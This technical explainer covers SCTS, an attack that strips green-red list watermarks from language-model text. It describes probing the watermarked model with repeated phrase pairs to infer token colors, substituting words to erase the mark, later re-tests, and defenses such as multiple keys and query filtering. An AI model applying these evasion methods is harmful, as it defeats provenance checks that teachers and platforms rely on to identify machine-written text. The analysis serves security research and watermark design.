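# Self Color Testing-based Substitution (SCTS): an attack on green-red list text watermarks

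## How a green-red list watermark works, and why rewriting only weakens it

Self Color Testing-based Substitution (SCTS) is a method for removing a statistical watermark from text written by a language model. Wu and Chandrasekaran presented it in *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions* at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A text watermark is a hidden pattern that a model's provider builds into the output so that anyone with the right key can test whether a passage came from that model. A teacher might test an essay, or a social media platform might test suspicious posts. People edit what they copy, so a useful watermark has to survive a fair amount of editing. SCTS is designed to remove the watermark while changing only a limited share of the words.

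SCTS targets green-red list watermarks, a family that began with Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Their scheme is usually called KGW, though the SCTS paper calls it UMD. Designers still build on it; *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), for example, adapts green lists to models that don't have to write from left to right.

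### Counting green tokens

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (typically 50,000 or more), converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. Before the draw, KGW uses a secret function to turn the last c tokens into a seed for a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, containing the rest. KGW then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model draws as usual. The split changes at each step because the last c tokens change.

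Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. The effect is large where many continuations are about equally good. With γ = 0.25, for example, the chance of drawing green rises from 25% to about 71%. But a nearly forced token will usually still appear even if it is red. If the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99% after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, it still comes up at least 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted this behavior, because a stricter version that forbids red tokens altogether would sometimes forbid "Obama". As a result, the watermark is faint in predictable text. Two of their failure cases are a hockey report written to a template and a news passage that the model had memorized.

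Detection does not require the model. Whoever holds the key recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of T scored tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unwatermarked text would give. Take γ = 0.25 and T = 200. Chance predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so a text with 100 of them has z ≈ 8.2. A threshold of 4 requires 75. Under the normal approximation, unwatermarked text passes that threshold about 3 times in 100,000.

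In a trial with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens each. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% passed the threshold of 4. Most of those that failed were predictable text of the kind just described.

### The choice of seed

The left hash is the rule that seeds the split from preceding tokens only. When an editor replaces one token, the color of the new token is a matter of chance. The replacement also changes the seeds at the next c positions, so the unchanged tokens there are now green only at rate γ. With c = 4, one substitution can strip the bias from five tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this effect attack amplification, and for the plain version of the rule they suggest a context of only two or three tokens.

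A longer context makes the green lists harder to discover. With c = 1, each preceding token has its own green list, and an observer with enough text can work out the list for a common word by noting which tokens follow it more often than expected. With larger c, each combination of preceding tokens has its own list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimate that tabulating all the lists by brute force takes on the order of V^(1+c) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion tokens at c = 1 and 125 trillion at c = 2.

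Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured something close to this. They fine-tuned a student model on 640,000 samples of watermarked text and checked whether its own writing then carried the mark. When the green list never changed, the student's text was nearly as strongly marked as the original. Its median p-value, the probability of so many green tokens arising by chance, was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. At c = 1 it was 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is still clear evidence of the mark. At c = 2 it was 0.1, so the mark was harder to learn, but it could still be learned. In a variant where the student had access to the teacher's probabilities, five times more training lowered the median p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

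One way to soften the trade-off is the "minimum" rule tested in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). It computes a pseudorandom number for each context token and uses the smallest as the seed. Changing a word affects a later position only if that word had the smallest number or its replacement does. If two of four context tokens disappear, the seed stays the same about half the time. An edit that would re-color all the next c positions under the plain hash therefore tends to re-color fewer under the minimum rule, which Wu and Chandrasekaran used in their experiments.

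The other refinement, the self hash, also uses the token being scored to compute the seed. This extra input makes the lists harder for an outsider to reconstruct, but the software must then check whether each candidate token would be green if chosen. In practice, Kirchenbauer and colleagues check only the 40 highest-scoring candidates.

Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, went the opposite way and dropped the context entirely. Their variant, Unigram, uses one fixed green list at every position, with the same δ and the same z-test. Replacing a word can now change only that word's color, whereas under KGW with c = 1 it can change two, and Zhao and colleagues prove that Unigram is twice as robust to edits. They are open about the cost. An attacker who collects enough output may guess the list, and they suggest that the provider could replace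 it from time to time. (Self hash with c = 1 ends up in the same place, since the token's own identity is then the only thing that seeds its color.)

### Why rewriting dilutes the mark

Wu and Chandrasekaran call an edit color-agnostic if whoever makes it has no information about which tokens are green. Ordinary paraphrasing by a person or another language model is color-agnostic, and so is translating a text into another language and back. A color-aware edit uses such information to replace green tokens with red ones. They begin their case for SCTS by arguing that color-agnostic edits cannot remove the watermark from a long enough text.

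The detector scores each token together with its context, so the relevant fragment is a run of c + 1 tokens. Some of these fragments come through a rewrite intact. They keep their old colors and are green at the rate p of the original watermarked text. All other fragments are new, and because the editor chose the words blindly, they are green at rate γ. If a share r of the fragments in the rewritten text is old, the overall green rate is

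q = rp + (1 − r)γ.

This is above γ whenever r is above zero. The expected test statistic is then

E[z] = (q − γ)√T / √(γ(1 − γ)),

which grows with the square root of the length: the surplus of green tokens rises in proportion to T, while the scatter expected from chance rises only as √T. Setting E[z] equal to the detection threshold z gives the critical length,

T = γ(1 − γ)z² / (q − γ)².

With γ = 0.25 again, a watermark with p = 0.5, and a rewrite that leaves 30% of the fragments intact, q = 0.325. The expected z is about 2.4 at 200 tokens, so the detector misses the text, but it crosses the detection threshold near 533 tokens and reaches about 4.9 at 800. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had given an equivalent formula the year before, in terms of how much more likely than chance each token is to be green.

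"Misses" and "catches" describe the average text. Individual scores vary around the expected z with a standard deviation of about 1, so in this example the detector would still flag about 7% of the 200-token texts and miss about a fifth of the 800-token texts. At the critical length, it would flag about half. Wu and Chandrasekaran also prove that the chance of evading detection falls exponentially as the text grows. Their bound is loose near the critical length, but by 2,000 tokens it limits that chance to about 0.5% in this example.

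The surplus q − γ equals r(p − γ), so the critical length is proportional to the inverse square of the surviving share. In the example, the critical length is 48 tokens for an untouched text, 533 with 30% of fragments left, and 4,800 with 10% left. The context size also matters, because a fragment survives only if all c + 1 of its tokens do. The table shows the effect of replacing 30% of the words at random positions, under the simplifying assumptions that each word is one token, p is still 0.5, and the watermark uses the plain hash.

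| Context size c | Fragments that survive | Critical length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Unigram) | 70% | 98 |
| 1 | 49% | 200 |
| 2 | 34% | 408 |
| 4 | 17% | about 1,700 |

The same amount of editing hides a text of a thousand tokens in one case and barely a paragraph in another.

Besides paraphrasing, a color-agnostic attacker can prompt the watermarked model for predictable text, where the bias has little effect. This lowers p, but the same algebra applies as long as p stays above γ. Wu and Chandrasekaran note that it also applies when the attacker combines the two approaches.

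### How far the argument holds

The argument depends mainly on the premise that r stays above some minimum regardless of text length. If r shrinks as the text grows, the √T in the formula may not be enough to compensate. Suppose 30% of fragments survive in a 200-token text but only 15% in an 800-token one. The expected z is then 2.4 in both, so the watermark is no easier to detect in the longer text.

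The dividing line is a surviving share that falls as 1/√T, where T is the length of the text. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) finds the same line by a more general route. It models an edited text as a mixture in which each token either keeps its link to the key or becomes noise. Detection succeeds on long enough texts if the surviving share stays constant, but no test can separate the text from human writing if the share falls faster than 1/√T. The paper proves this for the Gumbel-max watermark, which uses keyed random numbers instead of lists, so the result supports the green-red case only by analogy. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) uses the same mixture and also allows the surviving share to shrink with length.

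For the Gumbel-max watermark, Li and colleagues outperform existing detectors with a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole distribution of token scores with the one expected by chance. Such tests do not help with a green-red list. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) points out that each token is either green or not, so the tests reduce to the original count of green tokens.

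The share of fragments that survive is probably about constant when someone edits every paragraph in much the same way. Names, long words made of several tokens and stock phrases tend to reappear in any faithful paraphrase, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that even text rewritten by people paid to remove the watermark was usually detected after about 800 tokens. But survival isn't guaranteed. A rewrite that keeps no fragment has r = 0 and q = γ, so its expected z is zero at any length. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) accordingly requires the text to contain a long enough stretch close to something the watermarked model produced. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that an attacker with a second model good enough for a complete rewrite would not have needed the watermarked one. That argument concerns the attacker's motive and doesn't change the expected z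 of a complete rewrite.

A subtler problem with p is that Wu and Chandrasekaran assume the surviving fragments are as green as the original text was on average. The fragments most likely to survive are names and set phrases, which are often predictable, and the watermark is weakest in predictable text. If the surviving fragments were green at a rate of 0.35 instead of 0.5, the critical length in the example would rise from 533 tokens to about 3,300. The conclusion would still hold for "sufficiently long" text, but many essays and most posts are shorter than 3,300 tokens.

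The remaining premise is that colors are independent, and repetition breaks it. Under the left hash with c = 1, "Obama" after "Barack" has the same color every time, so the test counts ten uses of the name as ten pieces of evidence instead of one. Repetition doesn't change the expected z, which depends only on the average green rate, but it weakens the exponential bound and raises the false-positive rate, since repetitive human writing can look watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured slightly more false positives than the z-test predicts and found that counting each repeated fragment only once made the rate match the prediction. Repetition affects Unigram more, because single words recur far more often than word pairs. The limit that Zhao and colleagues prove for z in unwatermarked text also loosens as words repeat.

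The analysis so far assumes an editor who cannot see the colors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated what happens when the editor can, using the strict version of the scheme with γ = 0.5, c = 1 and a text of 1,000 tokens, all green. An editor who changes 200 tokens blindly creates about 200 red ones, which leaves z around 19. An editor who knows the lists can choose each replacement so that it is red and turns its neighbor red as well. The same 200 changes then create up to 400 red tokens and lower z to 6.3, and 250 changes lower it to zero. With a higher share of tokens changed, the green rate falls below γ, and z becomes more negative as the text gets longer. If 30% of tokens are changed this way, z is about −6.3 at 1,000 tokens and −8.9 at 2,000. SCTS tries to push the green rate below γ without the key, by probing the watermarked model for the colors and then replacing green words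 with red ones.

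## How SCTS infers colors and replaces words

The probing part of SCTS, self color testing (SCT), compares the colors of two words in a given context. A substitution routine uses the results to decide which words to replace.

### What the attacker needs

Wu and Chandrasekaran assume an attacker who can send requests to the watermarked model and read its replies. The attacker does not have the key or know the green share γ or the bias δ, but must know the context size c. The model must be good enough at following instructions to carry out an unusual request. A second, much smaller model, which may also be watermarked, proposes substitutes for each word. Wu and Chandrasekaran used DistilRoBERTa, which fills in blanked-out words.

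Unlike many paraphrasing attacks, SCTS doesn't need a capable unwatermarked model, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues' objection about the attacker's motive doesn't apply to it.

The least natural assumption is that the attacker knows c, which a provider has no reason to publish. Wu and Chandrasekaran say this assumption isn't strict and suggest guessing high, though they leave the idea to future work. Guessing high is plausible because c only determines how many preceding words the attacker has to hold fixed during a test. If the guess is too high, each repetition is longer, so a reply of a given length contains fewer of them. That is better than guessing too low, which could let a word's color change from one repetition to the next.

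### Comparing two words

Suppose a watermarked text contains the words "results show", and the small model proposes "indicate" in place of "show". Under the left hash with c = 1, the word "results" determines the green list for the next position, and therefore the colors of "show" and "indicate" there. SCT prompts the watermarked model to write a long, random-looking series of the phrases "results show" and "results indicate". After each "results", the model chooses the next word under the same green list as in the original text. If one of the two words is green and the other red, the watermark favors the green one at every repetition, so it appears more often.

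Let a be the model's natural preference, measured as the logarithm of the odds of the original word against the substitute without a watermark. The watermark changes these log-odds to

a + δ(g − g′),

where g is 1 if the original word is green and 0 if it is red, and g′ is the same for the substitute. With no natural preference and δ = 2, a green word wins about 88% of the choices against a red one. If both words are green, the two bonuses cancel, and the odds are the same as for two red words. The counts therefore cannot separate these two cases. That costs the attacker little, since neither pair offers a way to replace green with red.

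A chi-squared test decides whether the counts are too uneven to be chance. For two counts m and n that should be equal, the statistic is

χ² = (m − n)² / (m + n).

Suppose one word appears 40 times and the other 10. Then χ² is 18, and a value that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 trials. Counts of 27 and 23 give a χ² of only 0.32. Wu and Chandrasekaran set the threshold at a p-value of 0.01, or a χ² of about 6.6, so SCT classifies the first pair as different colors, with the more frequent word green, and the second pair as the same color. Because it matters which word is green, SCT has three possible results: the original is green and the substitute red, the reverse, or both have the same color.

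### One pass through the text

SCTS goes through the text once, from left to right. At each word, the small model proposes five substitutes, and SCT compares them with the original one at a time. If SCT classifies the original as green and a substitute as red, SCTS makes the replacement. If none of the five substitutes meets this condition, SCTS keeps the original word.

After each replacement, SCTS skips the next word because, under the left hash with c = 1, the replacement has already re-colored it. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, that word is now half as likely to be green as an untouched word, so testing it is a poor use of queries. If SCTS tested every word and SCT were always right, it could remove nearly all the green tokens, but it would have to change about 40% of the words instead of a third.

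Wu and Chandrasekaran call the skip a heuristic and keep it for larger contexts, where one replacement can re-color more than one later word. They drop it for Unigram and the self hash with c = 1, the two schemes with a fixed green list. For these schemes, SCT can also compare the two words without any context.

### The green rate after the attack

Wu and Chandrasekaran analyze an idealized version of the attack for the left hash with c = 1. Every word is one token, SCT is always right, and each of the k substitutes is green with probability γ, independently of the others. When SCTS tests a word, it makes a replacement if the word is green and at least one substitute is red. The probability of that is

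s = p(1 − γᵏ).

A replacement settles two positions. The new word is red, and its skipped neighbor is green with probability γ. A failed attempt settles one position, and the word there is green only if the original and all k substitutes are green, which has probability pγᵏ. Dividing the expected number of green tokens per step by the expected number of positions gives the long-run green rate:

q = (sγ + pγᵏ) / (1 + s).

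With p = 0.5, γ = 0.25 and k = 5, s is almost exactly 0.5, and q is about 0.084. Nearly all the remaining green tokens are skipped neighbors. The expected z is about −5.4 at 200 tokens and −10.9 at 800. SCTS changes s/(1 + s) of the words, about a third.

SCTS leaves fewer green tokens than expected by chance, whereas a color-agnostic rewrite leaves more, so extra length helps an attacker using SCTS. Each replacement affects the colors of two adjacent tokens, so those colors are no longer independent. Wu and Chandrasekaran therefore treat each such pair as a unit in their proof, and their bound on the chance of detection still shrinks exponentially with length. In the example, the bound is below one in ten million at 200 tokens. Even with a single substitute per word, the green rate would fall to about 0.16.

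The March 2024 preprint mistakenly describes a successful attempt as one in which all k substitutes are green, although its formula for s is correct. The ACL version corrects the wording and adds an argument for why a fixed green list fails. The main detection scores for SCTS are the same in both versions.

### When the counts mislead

The analysis depends on correct verdicts, which require the natural preference a to be small. Wu and Chandrasekaran describe SCT at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. They argue that it would then always produce the green word of a mixed pair, so SCT would never miss a difference in color. This holds as long as the model's preference for the red word is weaker than δ. But at temperature zero, even a slight steady preference between two words of the same color would make the model repeat one of them, and the counts would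 look like a difference in color. Wu and Chandrasekaran acknowledge "border cases" of this kind and reply that two words of the same color are equally likely in realistic use, where the temperature is above zero, but this is true only if a = 0.

Models asked for randomness usually have preferences. Tang, Uberti and Shlomi (2023) used a request very similar to SCT's in *Baselines for Identifying Watermarked Large Language Models* to get random bits from four early OpenAI models. They gave each model 20 random zeros and ones to continue, let it write 100 tokens and recorded the probability of a zero at each step. The results varied widely. One model's probabilities were spread in a rough bell shape, while another's were mostly near 0 or 1, so its next digit was usually almost certain. A bias of 2 rarely changes a choice that is almost certain, so the counts from such a model would mainly reflect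 whatever pattern it was following.

Even a moderate preference for one word can make the test give a wrong result. If a model naturally favors one word by 3 to 1, fifty repetitions of a same-color pair would split about 37 to 13, giving a χ² of 11.5 and a false verdict of "different colors". In a mixed pair, a preference of 7.4 to 1 for the red word would cancel a watermark with δ = 2. Tang and colleagues, who wanted to detect whether a model was watermarked at all, avoided this problem in one of their methods by comparing the model's random numbers with those of the same model without the watermark. An SCTS attacker has no such baseline. Wu and Chandrasekaran suggest a second query with the two words in reverse order, which would offset a preference for whichever word comes first but not a preference for a particular word.

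Wu and Chandrasekaran expect SCTS to become more effective as models get better at following instructions. Their evidence includes the base version of Llama-2-7B, which often failed at the task. It would write several of the requested phrases and then only the single words, without the context. The words then fell under other green lists, and the chi-squared test had too few usable phrases, which made a "same color" verdict more likely. The chat version had less of this trouble, and Vicuna, another chat model from the Llama family, had even less.

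The test is much more accurate with more usable phrases. If δ = 2, the model has no natural preference, and its choices are independent, the test judges a mixed pair correctly about 57% of the time with 12 usable phrases and about 92% of the time with 20.

Later work on randomness complicates this expectation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a coin flip in 200 separate calls and got heads 85% of the time. In three families of open models, they found that instruction-tuned versions were on average further from the requested distribution than their base versions. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that random integers also became less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 of its usable pairs of models. Better tuning may therefore produce both more usable phrases and stronger preferences.

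However, when Jang and colleagues asked for a whole list of examples in one reply instead of using separate calls, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match. SCT also gets its series in one reply, so the model's natural preferences may distort the results less. But a model that keeps its series balanced could also counteract the watermark by choosing the red word more often after a run of green ones. In either case, the choices in a series depend on one another, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that SCT wrongly judges same-color words to be different colors only 1% of the time.

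An attacker can't measure a model's preference once and correct for it, because the preference can change with the prompt's wording. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered "Tails" when asked in English for a fair coin toss, but leaned toward "Heads" when asked in French.

SCT can also make errors because it compares words, while the watermark colors tokens. If a word consists of two tokens, the counts mostly reflect the color of the first, because the first nearly determines the second, but the detector scores both. How text is split into tokens can also depend on the surrounding text. Tang and colleagues give the example of Google's Flan-T5, in which "5" is one token and "55" is a different single token. A word in the series may therefore be a different token than in the original text.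 Wu and Chandrasekaran assume that the token before the two words is the same in both phrases.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Wu and Chandrasekaran measured SCT's accuracy by comparing 1,000 verdicts from Vicuna with the true colors. Accuracy was at least 0.5 for every context size and hash they tried. They compared this with a rough chance level of 0.33, based on three possible answers. That comparison overstates SCT's advantage over chance, because the three answers are not equally common. With p = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, an original word and a randomly colored substitute have the same color half the time. A test that always answered "same color" would therefore also score 0.5, and an attack based on it would never change a word. In Wu and Chandrasekaran's attack experiments, SCTS lowered detection scores more than substitution without color testing did, which is better evidence that SCT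 provides real information.

The green rate can also be calculated when SCT makes mistakes. The values in the table are based on the assumptions that SCT is equally accurate whichever of the three answers is true, that its errors split evenly between the two wrong answers, and that errors on different substitutes are independent. The other assumptions are the same as in the example above.

| Accuracy of SCT | Words changed | Green rate | Expected z at 200 tokens |
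|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0.08 | −5.4 |
| 90% | 38% | 0.12 | −4.3 |
| 70% | 44% | 0.17 | −2.6 |
| 50% | 46% | 0.22 | −1.0 |

As accuracy falls, SCTS changes more words, but each change lowers the green rate less on average because many of the replaced words were already red. At 50% accuracy, the green rate is only just below γ, and a small change in the procedure can push it above. Wu and Chandrasekaran's estimate of the number of queries assumes that SCTS stops trying to replace a word as soon as a verdict marks it red. With that rule and 50% accuracy, SCTS changes only 35% of the words, but the green rate is about 0.27. The watermark is weakened but not removed, and the expected z reaches the threshold of 4 at about 6,600 tokens.

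## What later tests and attacks imply for watermark robustness

### The 2026 re-test

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared ten attacks on text watermarks using the same definitions of success and quality. They adapted the original code for the other attacks but wrote their own version of SCTS. They tested SCTS against KGW with δ = 2 on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 texts in each of four settings.

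The removal rate is the share of initially flagged texts that the detector no longer flags after the attack. A stricter measure is the share of all texts that are removed in this sense and also score at least 3 out of 5 from Prometheus, a language model built to grade other models' writing. The table includes the same measure for DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that rewrites the whole text without information about the colors.

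| Context size c | Green share γ | SCTS: mark removed | SCTS: removed with acceptable quality | DIPPER: removed with acceptable quality | Mean quality after SCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 22% | 20% | 59% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26% | 23% | 63% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 49% | 46% | 80% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 39% | 37% | 80% | 4.5 |

SCTS preserved text quality well, but in every setting the watermark remained detectable in more than half of the texts. It was also slow, taking roughly 24 to 27 minutes per text. With 100 texts per setting, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points, so the difference between 22% and 26% could easily be chance. The gap between SCTS and DIPPER is much too large to be chance.

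However, SCTS could replace at most 10% of the words in that comparison, while DIPPER could rewrite all of them. An attacker who had both tools and didn't mind a full rewrite would choose DIPPER. Wu and Chandrasekaran had claimed that SCTS removes more of the watermark for a given number of changed words, which that comparison didn't test.

### Why the re-test does not refute the 2024 result

In their 2024 experiments, Wu and Chandrasekaran got their strongest results with edit budgets of 25% to 35%, meaning that SCTS could change up to that share of the words. At a 10% budget, with the left hash and γ = 0.25, the detector missed 74% of the attacked texts at c = 1 and 72% at c = 4. Those figures include the 18% and 16% that it had missed before the attack. If those texts stayed undetected, SCTS removed the mark from about two thirds of the texts originally flagged. That is still three times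 the 22% that Li and colleagues measured at c = 1.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the detection threshold. Wu and Chandrasekaran used z = 4. Li and colleagues set the threshold to flag about 1% of unwatermarked texts, which corresponds to z of about 2.3 under the normal approximation. Many of the texts attacked in 2024 probably scored between those two values. Wu and Chandrasekaran also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text has a higher z-score than a randomly chosen human one; at 0.5, the detector cannot rank them. At a 10% budget and c = 1, the AUROC was still about 0.95. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for human text, the 2024 figures imply a mean of about 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.5 for attacked text. Only about a third of the attacked texts would then fall below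 2.3.

The 10% cap limits SCTS even if every color verdict is right, because SCTS works from left to right and leaves the rest of the text untouched once it reaches the cap. In the earlier example with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, SCTS with perfect color testing changes a third of the words it passes, so it reaches the cap after 30% of the text. For 200 tokens, the expected z falls from 8.2 to 4.1, compared with −5.4 after a full pass. About half of such texts would escape detection at a threshold of 4, but hardly any would at 2.3.

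The results at c = 3 have another problem, which makes them weak evidence about color-aware substitution. Li and colleagues list a context size of 1 for SCTS and give no separate value for the settings where the watermark used three tokens. A test that holds only one of the three tokens fixed measures colors under the wrong green lists. De-Mark, another attack that they ran with a context size of 1, removed the watermark from none of the 200 texts at c = 3. SCTS did better at c = 3 than at c = 1, presumably because a replacement can re-color the next three tokens even if SCTS chose it badly.

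The settings with c = 1 are a fair test of SCTS with a small edit budget, and it did poorly. They don't show whether SCTS would work on Llama 3.1 with the 25% to 35% budgets of the original experiments. Li and colleagues don't report how often the color verdicts were right, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from wrong verdicts and how much from the cap.

### Attacks with and without queries

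SCTS is one of several attacks that learn about the watermark from the model's own output. It needs live access to the model and a new round of tests for every text, but it doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The others make different demands:

- **Watermark stealing** needs a large collection of watermarked and ordinary text, and in the tests by Li and colleagues it removed the mark from 75% to 88% of the flagged texts but reached acceptable quality in only 41% to 53% of all texts.
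- **De-Mark** needs live queries and token scores, and removed the mark from 61% and 38% of the flagged texts in the two settings with c = 1.
- **B4** needs the original prompts and a collection of the model's output, and achieved removal with acceptable quality in 60% to 83% of texts, about level with DIPPER.

Attacks that never query the watermarked model can do at least as well as SCTS. In *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion*, Hwang, Park and Ok (2026) report an attack that let over 99% of texts evade detection across a range of watermarks, using only the text and a separate rewriting model. In *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that small changes to individual characters removed watermarks with fewer edits than word replacement or paraphrasing. Their basic attack needs no access to the model or the detector, but a stronger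 version needs a limited number of detector queries.

Someone with access to several watermarked models can also generate text without a detectable watermark. In *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) brought z-scores below 2 by averaging the output probabilities of three independently watermarked models. The watermark remained detectable when all the models used the same one.

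An attacker doesn't need to know which tokens are green, because a text of ordinary length only has to get below the detection threshold. Hwang and colleagues calculate that with γ = 0.5, a threshold of 4 and 230 tokens, the detector flags a text only if more than about 63% of its tokens are green. A rewrite that leaves 60% green therefore escapes detection, even though that is well above the 50% expected by chance. At 2,000 tokens the limit drops to about 54%, so the detector would flag a rewrite with 60% green tokens.

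Kirchenbauer and colleagues' objection about motive still applies to much of this evidence. In the main experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the watermarked texts came from OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, and the smallest rewriting model was Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone with that rewriter could have used it to write better text from scratch. The experiments show that rewriting removes the watermark, but not that a weak model can rewrite a much stronger model's text without losing its quality. SCTS avoids the objection, but few attackers lack a capable unwatermarked model, since anyone can download one such as Llama 3.1.

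### Defenses and their costs

**Changing the context size.** *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) and *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) both point out that a longer context makes the green lists harder to steal but the watermark easier to remove. Longer contexts also helped SCTS in the original experiments. With the left hash and a 25% budget, the AUROC fell from 0.70 at c = 1 to 0.53 at c = 4 and 0.36 at c = 8. The attacker knew c in those experiments, but keeping it secret may not help much, because SCTS with the wrong context size still removed 39% to 49% of the watermarks at c = 3.

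A shorter context makes the watermark more robust to editing, but that robustness also makes it easier to attribute a false statement to the provider. In an experiment in *No Free Lunch*, GPT-4 changed a few words in watermarked texts to make them inaccurate, and 94% of the altered texts still had z-scores above 4.

The published experiments test only one of the defenses discussed here, context size, against SCTS. Support for the others comes from evidence on different attacks or from inference about how SCTS works.

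If the provider picks one of several secret keys at random for each request, an SCTS attacker would often test colors under a different key from the one that marked the text. With three keys, only about a third of the tests would use the right green list. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, a stealing attack that forges watermarked text succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven. But with several keys, an attacker can average out the watermark by repeating a request. A removal attack that does this succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% with more than seven. The detector must also try every key and take the highest score, so it needs a higher threshold to keep false positives rare.

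**Limiting or spotting the probes.** In the running example, Wu and Chandrasekaran's formula gives about 1.8 requests per word, or more than 500 for a 300-word text. *No Free Lunch* reports that query limits greatly reduce the success of watermark stealing, but that attack collected 2.2 million tokens. If each SCTS reply contains fifty phrases of three tokens, attacking a 300-word text uses only about 80,000 tokens. A token limit that stops stealing could therefore still let an attacker process about two dozen texts.

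A provider could recognize the requests more easily by their form than by their volume, because few ordinary users ask hundreds of times for long series of two almost identical phrases. It could refuse such requests or answer them using a different watermark key, so that attackers learn nothing from the counts about the text under attack. However, a filter would sometimes catch harmless requests for repetitive text, and attackers could try to evade it by varying the wording or using several accounts. *No Free Lunch* recommends combining anomaly detection and query limits with identity checks.

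Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text gives candidate tokens keyed random scores and chooses among them in a series of pairwise comparisons. No token is simply green or red in a given context, so SCTS's three possible test results don't apply.

SynthID-Text also keeps a history of recent contexts so that it can leave repeated ones unmarked. A long series of the same phrases would therefore carry the mark only near the start, so a frequency test would have little to count. A provider could add this rule to KGW, but at c = 1 common words recur so often that ordinary text would lose much of its mark. At c = 4 the loss would be small, but editing would break the mark more easily. An attacker could also avoid this rule by spreading the repetitions over separate requests, though this would take perhaps fifty times as many.

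Neither feature protects SynthID-Text from rewriting. Li and colleagues tested an implementation from a public toolkit on texts from Llama and Qwen models. When a language model rephrased the texts, the watermark disappeared from 178 of the 192 that the detector had flagged (93%), compared with about 78% for KGW on the same two models. Of those 178 rewrites, 170 had acceptable quality. One likely reason for the higher removal rate is that this version of SynthID-Text scores fragments of five tokens, so changing a single word can disturb five scores.

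A full pass of SCTS pushes the green rate below γ, which is itself suspicious. After SCTS with no effective limit on edits, the 2024 AUROC at c = 4 was 0.13, so a detector that ranked texts by how few green tokens they had would have scored 0.87. A two-sided test, which flags both very high and very low z-scores, would catch many of these texts. The threshold would only have to rise from 4 to about 4.2 to keep the false-positive rate the same.

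An attacker could respond by stopping earlier. In the running example, the expected z reaches zero when SCTS has changed about 20% of the words. The attacker can't calculate that point without knowing γ and p, but doesn't need to hit it exactly. For 200 tokens, changing about 10% to 30% of the words keeps the expected z between −4 and 4. For 800 tokens, the range narrows to about 15% to 25%. Stopping early leaves too few green tokens at the beginning of the text and too many at the end, so a detector that scored each part separately could still catch it. To avoid this, the attacker would have to spread the edits over the whole text.

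### The case against any strong watermark

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that no watermark can be strong. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove without a substantial loss of quality. They assume that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that often preserve its quality. They also assume that a reasonably short chain of such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

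The attacker then changes the text repeatedly and rejects every change that makes it worse. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice among all good answers and hardly depends on the starting text. The share of surviving fragments, r, approaches zero, and a detector that flags few good answers in general will rarely flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key or need to know which watermark the provider uses, so the argument applies to SynthID-Text as well as KGW.

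The premise about chains of changes is the hardest to satisfy. Small edits may not be able to turn an essay built on one argument into an essay built on another, because the versions in between make no sense. The attacker's judgment of quality also has to be reliable over many steps. Li and colleagues ran a version of this attack for up to 200 steps per text. It removed the KGW watermark from between 61% and 81% of the flagged texts, depending on the model, but quality was acceptable in only 26% to 39% of all texts. On every model, a single paraphrase by DIPPER more often removed the watermark with acceptable quality. The argument is a reason to doubt that a better watermark will ever stop a patient attacker, but ordinary rewriting is the larger threat at present.

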